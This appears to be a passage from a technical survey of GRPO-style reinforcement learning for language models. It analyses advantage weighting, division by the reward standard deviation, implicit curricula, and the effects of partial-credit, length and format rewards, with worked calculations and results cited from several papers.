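Bay and Yearick also say that the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update. That is true in the one-parameter model, where the contrast S₊ − S₋ always equals 1. In a large network, the contrast's length varies, and it tends to be longest when one side contains a single rollout, because nothing averages out that rollout's peculiarities. If the gradients of different rollouts were all equally long and at right angles to each other, the longer contrast would exactly offset the smaller standard deviation, and GRPO's update would have the same length for every mixed group. The identity would still be exact, but the length of one update would be a poor measure of how much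 of it is useful signal. Averages over many groups are a better guide.

### Choosing the weight first

Because the methods share a direction, a developer can also choose an objective first and derive the advantages from it. In the recipe given by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the developer picks a function F of the pass rate, evaluates its derivative at the observed success rate k/G, and multiplies the mean-only advantages by the result. They call F a surrogate reward because training maximizes it in place of the pass rate.

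Thrampoulidis and colleagues give an example that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the fraction of wrong answers, 1 − k/G. In large groups, the weight becomes √((1 − p)/p), where p is the pass rate. This is 4.4 at a pass rate of 0.05, 1 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.95, so it keeps most of GRPO's emphasis on hard prompts and removes its emphasis on easy ones. The matching surrogate is arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). They interpret the second term, which peaks at a pass rate of 0.5, as a regularizer that encourages the model to keep some probability on other solution paths. They also show that the change is effectively equivalent to the prioritized sampling in Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained more often on prompts it did badly on. Drawing a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its advantages.

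But a finite group of rollouts can't produce every weight. Zheng (2026) proves in *RL2ML* that if the coefficient on the correct rollouts depends only on how many rollouts are correct, w(p) is a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1. Davis and Recht's binomial sum has the same form. A polynomial is finite at p = 0, so it can't match 1/p or 1/√(p(1 − p)), which grow without bound as p approaches 0. With eight rollouts, no prompt, however hard, can have a weight above √7 ≈ 2.65 under GRPO or 7 under MaxRL. The pass@k weight is itself a polynomial, so a group of at least k rollouts can match it exactly.

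Zheng uses this result to build a family of objectives with weights close to p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives MaxRL, while GRPO behaves roughly like γ = 0.5 on hard prompts. When γ is above 1, the method scales up the updates from groups with very few correct answers more than MaxRL does. According to Zheng's variance formula, the noise grows with the square of this extra scaling.

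### Does GRPO favor medium prompts or extreme ones?

Published descriptions of these methods seem to contradict each other. Decugis and colleagues write that GRPO with only the mean subtracted focuses on medium-difficulty problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy or very hard prompts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that plain reinforcement learning and GRPO both favor easier questions.

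These statements are compatible, because they measure the same gradient in different units. The expected update is w(p) ∇p, and ∇p is itself small when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. In the one-parameter model, a step of fixed length moves the pass rate in proportion to p(1 − p), so the update size is w(p) · p(1 − p). In large groups this gives:

| | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 | Update size at p = 0.05 | Update size at p = 0.5 | Update size at p = 0.95 |
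|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Log objective | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds | 21 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO's weight is lowest at a pass rate of 0.5, but its update size is highest there. Medium prompts produce the largest updates under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. A medium prompt's update is 5.3 times that of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 under Dr. GRPO, which omits standardization, and 2.3 times under GRPO, which includes it. Standardization therefore reduces the emphasis on medium prompts without reversing it. Making hard prompts produce larger updates than medium ones requires something like the log objective.

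Zhou and colleagues use a third unit, the gradient of log p. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, plain reinforcement learning multiplies that gradient by p, and GRPO multiplies it by √(p/(1 − p)). GRPO's factor is 0.23 at a pass rate of 0.05, 1 at 0.5 and 4.4 at 0.95. (Zhou and colleagues derive this for the part of the output that contains the model's reasoning, but the factors are the same.) Both methods favor easy prompts relative to an objective that weights all prompts' log-probabilities equally, while GRPO favors both extremes relative to one that weights all pass rates equally. Whether a method favors hard prompts therefore depends on the objective it is compared with.

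When an update helps one prompt at another's expense, the weight determines whether the trade raises the objective. The update size indicates how strongly each prompt is currently affecting the shared parameters, and it relies on a stronger assumption, that sensitivity follows p(1 − p). Two prompts with the same pass rate can differ in how easily training changes that rate, so Zheng treats sensitivity as a separate quantity for each prompt.

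Tajwar and colleagues measured the gradients of individual competition problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found that MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO or RLOO on prompts with pass rates near zero. This fits the table, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. MaxRL's advantages are largest when successes are rare, and large advantages would make the measured gradients larger even if those gradients were mostly noise.

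### How much does standardization reallocate in a real dataset?

Bay and Yearick apply the one-parameter update sizes to the Big-Math solve rates. They add up the update sizes of all the problems and calculate what share comes from each range of difficulty, first in the large-group limit:

| Share of total update size | Without standardization | With standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
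| Solve rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

In this limit, standardization nearly doubles the share of the extreme prompts. With groups of eight the effect is much smaller, because GRPO's updates on extreme prompts fall well short of their large-group size. In Bay and Yearick's simulation the shares were only 14.3% and 17.0%. (The small difference between 13.9% and 14.3% must come from other details of the simulation, since group size doesn't affect the balance under a mean-only baseline.)

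So the large-group figure is too high for a typical run, perhaps by a factor of four. Both figures also combine nearly unsolved problems with nearly mastered ones. Big-Math has more problems that Llama-3.1-8B always solved than problems it never solved, so a good part of the extra emphasis may go to prompts from which the model has little left to learn.

### The implicit curriculum at work

The same formula weights prompts differently as their pass rates rise. For example, if a batch has two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, the harder one accounts for 16% of their combined update size under Dr. GRPO. When the pass rates later reach 0.95 and 0.5, its share is 84%. The harder prompt's share rises from 30% to 70% under GRPO, and from 66% to 91% under the log objective.

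As a prompt's pass rate p rises during training, its update size under Dr. GRPO and GRPO grows until p reaches 0.5 and then shrinks. Under the log objective, the update size is 1 − p, so it is largest at the start and shrinks as p rises.

The one-parameter model also gives the time a prompt needs to reach a pass rate of 0.5, if its parameter follows the expected update. The table shows this time relative to that of a prompt that starts at 0.25 under the same formula:

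| Starting pass rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, groups of 8 | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 17 | 8.5 | 10 | 3.2 |

In every column, easier prompts reach a pass rate of 0.5 before harder ones. This is true even of the log objective, whose updates are largest on the hardest prompts, because easier prompts start closer to 0.5 and their pass rates respond more to each step. The formulas differ in how long the hard prompts take. Under Dr. GRPO, the update to a very hard prompt is roughly proportional to its pass rate, so progress is very slow at first and then compounds. Under the log objective, the parameter moves at nearly full speed from the beginning.

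Group size matters almost as much as the formula here. GRPO with eight rollouts is closer to Dr. GRPO than to its own large-group limit, and a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 0.01 takes longer to learn under MaxRL with eight rollouts than under GRPO with very large groups. These times are averages, and times for individual prompts would vary widely because most small groups from very hard prompts contain no correct rollout and so give no gradient.

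Bay and Yearick's simulation shows the same pattern with actual sampling. Over 150 steps, the average solve rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. It rose fastest with dynamic sampling, which generated 3.5 times as many rollouts. Part of GRPO's lead may come from larger updates rather than from the balance between prompts. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that never exceeds 0.5, which at least doubles every update at an equal learning rate.

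In a language model, training on one prompt can change the pass rate on another, but the table and the simulation leave this out. If an easier prompt needs similar skills, its updates can help the model start learning from the hard prompt sooner. If the two prompts conflict, the one with larger updates can lower the hard prompt's pass rate, and the model may never learn from the hard prompt.

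## Should advantages be divided by the standard deviation of the rewards?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division from GRPO because it causes a "question-level difficulty bias", in which very easy and very hard prompts count for more than medium ones. Defenders of the division see it as a sensible way to choose a step size for each prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight responses, dividing has helped slightly in some experiments and not at all in others. With graded rewards for predicting random events, dividing can train the model toward the wrong prediction.

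Unequal weights are a "bias" only if equal weights are correct. Equal weights are correct if the aim is to maximize the average pass rate on the training prompts, which resembles the accuracy that developers report. But a run has a limited number of steps, and training on a different objective may produce a higher average pass rate by the end. Similarly, developers usually judge classifiers by accuracy but train them on a different loss.

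### When does the choice of objective matter?

Davis and Recht are neutral in this dispute, but their comparison with classification supports neutrality only under one condition. The two standard losses they mention, hinge loss and log loss, have the same best solutions when a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly. The equivalent condition for a language model is that it can reach a pass rate of 1 on all training prompts at once.

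When a model has limited capacity, improving on some prompts can mean getting worse on others, and the objective h affects which of these trades training favors. Suppose an update would raise a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.08 and lower a medium prompt's from 0.50 to 0.45. The average pass rate falls, so the update is a loss under Dr. GRPO's objective. Under the arcsine objective, which GRPO approaches in very large groups, the update is a gain because the hard prompt adds 0.122 and the medium one subtracts 0.100. With groups of eight, the hard prompt adds about 0.073 and the medium one subtracts about 0.093, so GRPO's objective falls too. At common group sizes, the two objectives still differ on some trades, but on fewer than the large-group formula suggests.

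Neutrality also relies on each prompt having a fixed set of correct answers, with rewards of 0 and 1.

### Why can the division cause overconfidence?

Some prompts ask about partly random events, such as whether a laboratory experiment will succeed, so the best answer is a probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) study this case in *Uncalibrated Reasoning: GRPO Induces Overconfidence for Stochastic Outcomes*. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Bereket and Leskovec found that removing the division by the standard deviation can improve the calibration of the model's probabilities but slows optimization.

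A small calculation shows how the division can have this effect. Suppose many prompts describe situations that look the same to the model, and the event happens in 70% of them. The model states a probability q and gets the reward

R = 1 − (y − q)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many such prompts, this reward is highest at q = 0.7.

All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so they share the same y. Let their stated probabilities scatter slightly around a current average of m. If the event happened, higher answers earn more, and the reward rises with q at a rate of 2(1 − m). If it did not happen, the reward falls at a rate of 2m. With only the group mean subtracted, the average push on the stated probability is

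0.7 · 2(1 − m) − 0.3 · 2m = 2(0.7 − m)

This is zero at m = 0.7, as it should be.

The standard deviation of the rewards in a group is proportional to the same rates, 2(1 − m) if the event happened and 2m if it did not. Dividing by it makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, so the average push is now proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for every m, and the model keeps raising its stated probability toward certainty.

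At m = 0.9, for example, a non-event should push the model down nine times as hard as an event pushes it up, because 0.9 was a much worse prediction of the non-event. The division removes exactly this difference, and the more common outcome wins. (The constant that implementations add to the standard deviation limits the effect once the rewards in a group become almost equal.)

This doesn't happen with a mathematics prompt that has one known answer, because the division changes the prompt's weight but not which answer earns the most reward. The argument against the division is much stronger for forecasting tasks, because more training or a larger model would not fix the problem.

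### Does the division amplify noise?

A prompt whose rewards hardly vary gives little information about which rollouts are better, so dividing by the small standard deviation could amplify noise. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act over several turns and sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. They measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from the regularizers, which were a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output.

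The part of the gradient from the rewards grew steadily with reward variance, while the part from the regularizers was about the same in all six groups. As reward variance falls, the useful signal therefore shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so the regularizers, which push the model in much the same way whatever the prompt, make up more of the update. Wang and colleagues argue that this leads to "template collapse", in which the model's reasoning varies between rollouts but hardly depends on the prompt. They describe the reward gradient at the lowest variance as "substantial" in one place and as nearly vanishing in another, so its size there is less certain than the overall trend.

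This evidence is a weak argument against dividing by the standard deviation, and it may even support doing so. Wang and colleagues analyze a formula that subtracts only the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the reward part on low-variance prompts and leave the regularizers unchanged, so the regularizers would dominate less. The problem doesn't arise in this form in a run with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus.

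Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the sampling noise along with the signal. In a batch of two prompts with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.5 and groups of eight rollouts, the hard prompt supplies 16% of both the average update and the noise variance without the division. With the division, it supplies 20% of the average update and 25% of the noise variance. The shares of the average update come from the one-parameter model, and the shares of the noise variance assume that the gradients of different rollouts are equally long and at right angles to each other. The extra weight on the hard prompt therefore makes the update slightly less precise at this group size.

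### Is reward variance a guide to step size?

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation with an argument about curvature, which measures how quickly a function's slope changes. A long step can overshoot when a function curves strongly, so the usual safe step size is inversely proportional to a bound on the curvature. Training can therefore take longer steps on prompts whose pass rates curve less.

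Their model is simpler than a language model in several ways:

- Each prompt has exactly one correct answer.
- Every possible answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a normalizing constant.
- Each step uses the exact gradient for one randomly chosen prompt, with no sampling noise.
- In the main theorem, the features of different prompts are at right angles, so an update on one prompt leaves every other pass rate unchanged.

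Under the first two assumptions, the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most 4X²p(1 − p), where X bounds the size of the features and p(1 − p) is the variance of the rewards. The one-parameter model has a similar bound, because its second derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), is never larger in size than p(1 − p). Prompts with low reward variance therefore have low curvature, so dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step where a longer step is safe.

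The convergence result compares how much progress each method guarantees. With n prompts and σ for the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, one step raises that prompt's pass rate, on average, by at least

‖∇p‖² / (2nX²) without the division, and

‖∇p‖² / (5nX²σ) with it.

The second guarantee, GRPO's, is 2/(5σ) times the first. This ratio is 1.8 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 0.8 at a pass rate of 0.5, and the two guarantees are equal at pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Over a whole run, GRPO has the better average guarantee if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. Ge and colleagues write this condition as C(T) < 1, where C(T) is 2.5 times that average. The condition held in their runs on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, where C(T) ended at 0.28 on the easier problems and 0.45 on the harder ones.

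This compares guarantees, and a method can make much more progress than it is guaranteed to make. The condition already held during the first 100 iterations on GSM8K, when the methods performed alike, so Ge and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a visible gap. The theorem also measures convergence by how small the gradient becomes, which doesn't show whether the model has learned a prompt. A prompt's gradient is small when the model has mastered it, but also when the model almost never solves it.

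Ge and colleagues' argument supports longer steps on low-variance prompts, but it doesn't show that the divisor should be the standard deviation, as in GRPO. The curvature bound is proportional to the variance, so the natural step would divide by the variance, which leads to the log-odds objective. Within their model, such a step is safe at a small enough learning rate and has a better guarantee than GRPO's on very hard prompts.

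Small groups also limit how well the division can track curvature. In a mixed group of eight rollouts, the measured standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can increase one prompt's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.5. With 64 rollouts, the factor can reach 4.

### What if prompts affect each other?

Ge and colleagues tested the assumption that prompts don't interfere with each other. They compared the model's internal representations of 1,000 pairs of questions and found an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but became more coupled as it continued.

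Even small overlaps between prompts' gradients can matter if most of them have the same sign. If 64 prompts in a batch have gradients of equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.05, the overlaps contribute about three times as much to the squared length of the total update as the individual gradients do. Developers also want training on one problem to help with others, which can't happen if the gradients are exactly orthogonal.

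For this reason, Ge and colleagues also analyze IS-GRPO, whose guarantee doesn't need the assumption. IS-GRPO chooses each prompt with probability proportional to σ, then divides the prompt's gradient by σ. The two factors cancel, so with exact gradients the average update points in the direction that raises the plain average pass rate fastest. The theorem that allows prompts to interact therefore applies to a method with the same objective as Dr. GRPO. It shows a benefit from spending more samples on prompts with varied rewards, but it doesn't justify giving prompts with very high or very low pass rates more weight in the objective.

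The simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* has a similar limitation. GRPO reaches an average pass rate of 0.99 on the hardest quarter of prompts, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, but much of this lead comes from larger updates overall, which have the same effect as a higher learning rate. With groups of eight, the average GRPO update is 2.8 times as large as Dr. GRPO's at a pass rate of 0.05 and 2.1 times as large at 0.5. Multiplying Dr. GRPO's learning rate by 2.1 would make the two equal at 0.5 and leave GRPO's update about 1.3 times as large at 0.05. Only that remaining difference comes from the changed balance between prompts.

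The simulated prompts share no parameters, so favoring the hard ones never hurts performance on the others. The simulation can therefore show that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning on isolated hard prompts, but not whether it produces a better model overall. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight on hard prompts improves generalization.

### Comparisons in language models

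Ge and colleagues compared three versions of the advantage in real training. All three subtract the group's mean reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the second version divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, and the third doesn't divide. The batch-wide version is a useful control because it changes the size of the updates without changing the balance between prompts in a batch.

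They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K for 500 iterations, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on 256 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Both runs used groups of eight and trained only small add-on matrices, a common way to save memory. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across three random seeds. For the larger model, accuracy is the average of three measurements taken late in training on the training problems.

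| Divisor | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

On the smaller model, GRPO beat the version without division by 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points and the batch-wide version by 1.1 to 2.6 points, so somewhat more than half of the gain seems to come from the balance between prompts. On the hard GSM8K problems, GRPO's 1.8-point lead over the batch-wide version is less than two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three seeds.

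The learning rate is unlikely to explain why GRPO did better here. Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates for each version and reported all results at the rate that was best for the version without division. They say the results were similar when each version used its own best rate. Their optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, which removes most of the confounding between step size and balance that affects the simulation.

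The gap was largest in the middle of training. After 300 iterations on the hard GSM8K problems, accuracy was about 85% with GRPO and 78% without division. By iteration 500, the difference had shrunk to 2.9 points. This suggests that division mainly changes the path of training. A longer run would show whether the remaining gap closes.

On the 7B model, the final scores of the three versions differed by no more than the variation between seeds. Ge and colleagues suggest this is because the model already solved 68% of the training problems at the start. Few prompts had mixed groups, and those had similar pass rates, so the division had little effect on their relative weights. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above the version without division, which suggests that avoiding solved prompts helped more here than rescaling the others.

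In another 7B run, on harder MATH problems, GRPO scored about 6 points higher than the version without division on AMC, a separate set of competition problems. That would support the explanation, since more of the training problems were still unsolved. But each version was trained with only one seed and the test set is small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs, and compared dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards with dividing them by the mean reward, as MaxRL does. Early exploratory runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance. Yang notes that these runs were not a controlled comparison. They also don't show what happens without division, because both versions use it.

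*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* proposes a compromise for models that reason about images. It sorts samples by difficulty, judged from the image's visual complexity and the model's confidence, and uses one standard deviation for each difficulty level. Advantages in a few extreme groups are then no longer divided by those groups' own very small standard deviations. The paper reports an average improvement of 11.3% over an existing open-source model, but that figure includes the effect of the training itself, so it doesn't show how much the shared standard deviation contributed.

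The clearest preference for leaving out the division comes from a task without simple right-or-wrong rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each sentence a confidence score that matched how consistently the model gave the same information when sampled repeatedly. They subtracted only the group mean, and reported that this reduced difficulty bias and worked better in practice. Their reward added separate scores for correctness, confidence that matches consistency, calibration against the facts, and format. A group's standard deviation then depends on how the developers scale and combine those scores as well as on how often the model is right, so the result is weak evidence about mathematics tasks with rewards of 0 and 1.

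## How does the reward function change which prompts teach?

When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate determines how much the rewards for a prompt vary. Many runs use other rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, a bonus for short answers, a judge's grade or a learned reward model's score. With these rewards, two prompts with the same pass rate can contribute very different amounts to training. A prompt that the model always or never solves can produce some of the largest advantages in the batch.

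The limit that reward spread puts on a prompt's gradient isn't specific to rewards of 0 and 1. If μ is the prompt's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖E[(R − μ) · ∇ log π(y | x)]‖ ≤ σ · √E[‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²]

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient nearly vanishes when the standard deviation of its rewards, σ, is small, including under PPO. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't fix this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so such a prompt still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

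In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) link the variance of a prompt's rewards to how far the prompt could move the model. They measure this distance as the KL divergence between the starting model and the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², the divergence is exactly σ²/(2β²). For rewards of 0 and 1 with pass rate p, it is approximately p(1 − p)/(2β²) when β is large. They call this second expression a lower bound, but at p = 0.9 and β = 1 it equals 0.045, while the divergence is 0.035.

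GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, so even a tiny spread in rewards produces full-sized advantages. The effect of a new reward term therefore depends heavily on whether the advantage formula includes this division, although Shen and colleagues list changes to the reward separately from changes to the advantage.

### Partial credit

Suppose a programming prompt comes with ten tests, and a program earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all of them. If the model samples eight programs and none passes every test, every advantage is zero. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that even when a group includes a success, GRPO gives all the failures the same negative advantage, however close they came to passing.

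Rewarding the share of tests passed can give failing programs different rewards, so a prompt with a pass rate of zero can still produce an update. Suppose the eight programs pass 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 of 10 tests. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The two best programs each get an advantage of +0.2, or +1.41 after dividing by the standard deviation. The two worst get the same values with a minus sign, and the middle four get zero.

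When the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, training maximizes the expected share of tests passed, which is the average of the ten tests' pass rates. Each test therefore acts like a small prompt with a tenth of the weight. If a program passed each test independently with probability 0.5, it would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A group of eight programs would contain a full solution less than 1% of the time, but its eight scores would almost never all be equal. Real tests are far from independent (a program that crashes fails them all), so scoring by the share of tests passed usually helps less than this example suggests.

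Rewarding the share of tests passed can also reinforce programs that don't attempt the problem. Suppose the expected output in four of the ten tests is −1, meaning that no solution exists. A program that always prints −1 passes those four tests, while a serious attempt with a bug might pass two. If seven rollouts print −1 and one is the serious attempt, GRPO gives the serious attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Once all eight print −1, their rewards tie at 0.4 and the group again provides no learning signal. The pass rate is still zero, and serious attempts are rarer than before.

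Partial credit also changes the balance between prompts. If four programs pass all ten tests and four pass nine, subtracting only the mean reward gives advantages of ±0.5 under an all-or-nothing reward but ±0.05 when the reward is the share of tests passed, so fixing the last bug counts a tenth as much. A prompt whose programs pass anywhere from zero to ten tests keeps much larger advantages. Without division by the standard deviation, partial credit therefore shifts emphasis from nearly solved prompts to those with widely scattered scores. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the nearly solved prompt's advantages to ±1, and an extra bonus for passing every test has a similar effect.

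### Graded scores below the pass mark

A graded reward scale that ranks wrong answers has the same effect as partial credit. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of candidate solutions, one right and one wrong. The model rates each candidate −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 if the ratings strongly favor the right candidate, 0.5 if they slightly favor it, −1 if they tie or moderately favor the wrong one, and −2 if they strongly favor the wrong one.

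In one example from Garg and colleagues, the group mean is −1.125, as seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give. A reward of −1 is for picking the wrong candidate, yet a rollout with that reward has an advantage of +0.125. In an early batch of GRPO training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues say this reinforces wrong behavior. Their method, CoRPO, uses the group mean or a pass mark, here 0, as the baseline, whichever is higher. The same rollout then has an advantage of −1.

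The sign of an advantage matters less than this argument suggests. While a prompt's groups all average below the pass mark, CoRPO's baseline is constant, and a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update. In a simple model with a separate parameter for every answer, that update raises the probability of any answer whose reward is above the prompt's average, even if the reward is negative. CoRPO pushes down an answer with a reward of −1, but it pushes down an answer with a reward of −2 twice as hard, so on average the first still gains probability relative to the second. CoRPO does change individual updates, which move more probability to answers outside the group.

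CoRPO's effect on the balance between prompts is also small in the simplest case. With rewards of +1 and −1, groups of eight and no division, the weight formula derived earlier gives a weight of 1.75 at every pass rate for a mean-only baseline. The weight for CoRPO is 2 on very hard prompts and falls to 1.75 on very easy ones.

The measured differences are small as well. Average accuracy over 16 samples was as follows:

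| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues also claim that CoRPO creates an implicit curriculum in which harder problems come in later. Halfway through training on code, pass@16 on hard code problems was 75.6% with CoRPO and 87.0% with GRPO. By the end, it was 80.9% with CoRPO and 81.7% with GRPO. These results are consistent with a curriculum, but they would look the same if the model simply learned hard problems more slowly with CoRPO.

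### Length and format terms

Developers often add a small reward for short answers. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct, and the length term gives four of them a total reward of 1.00 and the other four 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1, the same values it assigns when four answers are right and four are wrong. The solved prompt would contribute nothing without the length term, but now it trains the model to be brief as strongly as a half-solved prompt trains it to be correct.

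Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005, a hundredth of those in the half-right group, as the developer presumably intended. Under GRPO, the constant that implementations add to the standard deviation would have to be on the order of 0.005 to make much difference.

The length term therefore affects advantages mostly in groups where correctness doesn't vary. In a half-right group, two equally correct answers whose rewards differ by 0.01 have GRPO advantages only 0.02 apart, while in the all-correct group they are 2 apart. This effect can become large late in training, when the model solves many prompts every time. Since all non-silent groups have the same sum of squared advantages under GRPO, length accounts for at least 60% of a batch's total if 60 of 100 groups differ only in length and 40 differ in correctness. A filter that discards silent groups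 won't remove the length-only groups if it uses total reward, because their rewards no longer tie.

A length reward also applies to prompts the model never solves. If all eight answers are wrong and four of them are short, GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. The hardest prompts then train the model to stop early, even though it may need to reason longest on them.

This may partly explain the results in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where reasoning models trained on competition mathematics received one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the models were earning nearly the full length reward, while correctness fell. With GRPO, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% after, and the share of its answers over the limit fell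 from 91.5% to 10.8%.

On a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly explains this, because it cancels the weight completely when the answers in a group differ only in their length reward. But Liu and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with a method that applies the weights after the division, so there must be another cause. They attribute the insensitivity to the length reward being much easier to earn.

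Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all receive a reward of zero, so length matters only on prompts the model can already solve. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised GRPO's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, which was still below the 55.4% measured before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

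Format rewards work in the same way but usually do less harm. Early in training, some answers to an unsolved prompt may follow the required layout while others don't, so the prompt trains the model to follow the layout. Once every answer follows it, the format reward no longer affects the advantages.

### Length rewards that depend on the pass rate

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, do the opposite on hard prompts and reward long failures. Let s be a length score between 0 and 1, p̂ the share of correct answers in the group, and α a constant below ½. The reward is

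1 − α · s · p̂ for a correct answer, and α · s · (1 − p̂) for a wrong one.

Because α is below ½, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Correct answers score higher when they are shorter, especially on easy prompts, and wrong answers score higher when they are longer, especially on hard prompts. Lin and colleagues model this design on how people try many approaches to an unfamiliar problem and condense their reasoning once they have mastered it.

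Training treats p̂ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. With the mean subtracted and large groups, the expected update is

∇p + α(1 − p) · ∇E[s] − α · ∇E[s · c]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lin and colleagues derive an equivalent decomposition. When the pass rate is close to zero, almost all that remains is α · ∇E[s], which makes answers longer. When it is close to 1, the update mainly makes them shorter. A prompt the model never solves therefore says nothing about what a correct answer looks like. The method bets that longer attempts will eventually include one.

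When a group's answers are all wrong or all correct, p̂ is exactly 0 or 1, and the pass rate can't moderate the length term. Each wrong answer gets a reward of α · s, and each correct one gets 1 − α · s. If the run also divides by the standard deviation, α cancels, so even a very small length term produces full-sized advantages.

Lin and colleagues trained five models with groups of eight. The largest, Qwen3-14B, reached a pass@64 of 57.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 51.5% with GRPO, a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% with GRPO to 21.3% on AIME 2024, but fell from 68.9% to 66.9% on the easier MATH-500 set. The results are more encouraging for problems at the edge of a model's ability than for ordinary accuracy.

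### Several rewards in one sum

Adding up rewards loses information before any normalization. If correctness and format are worth one point each, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both get 1, so the algorithm treats them the same.

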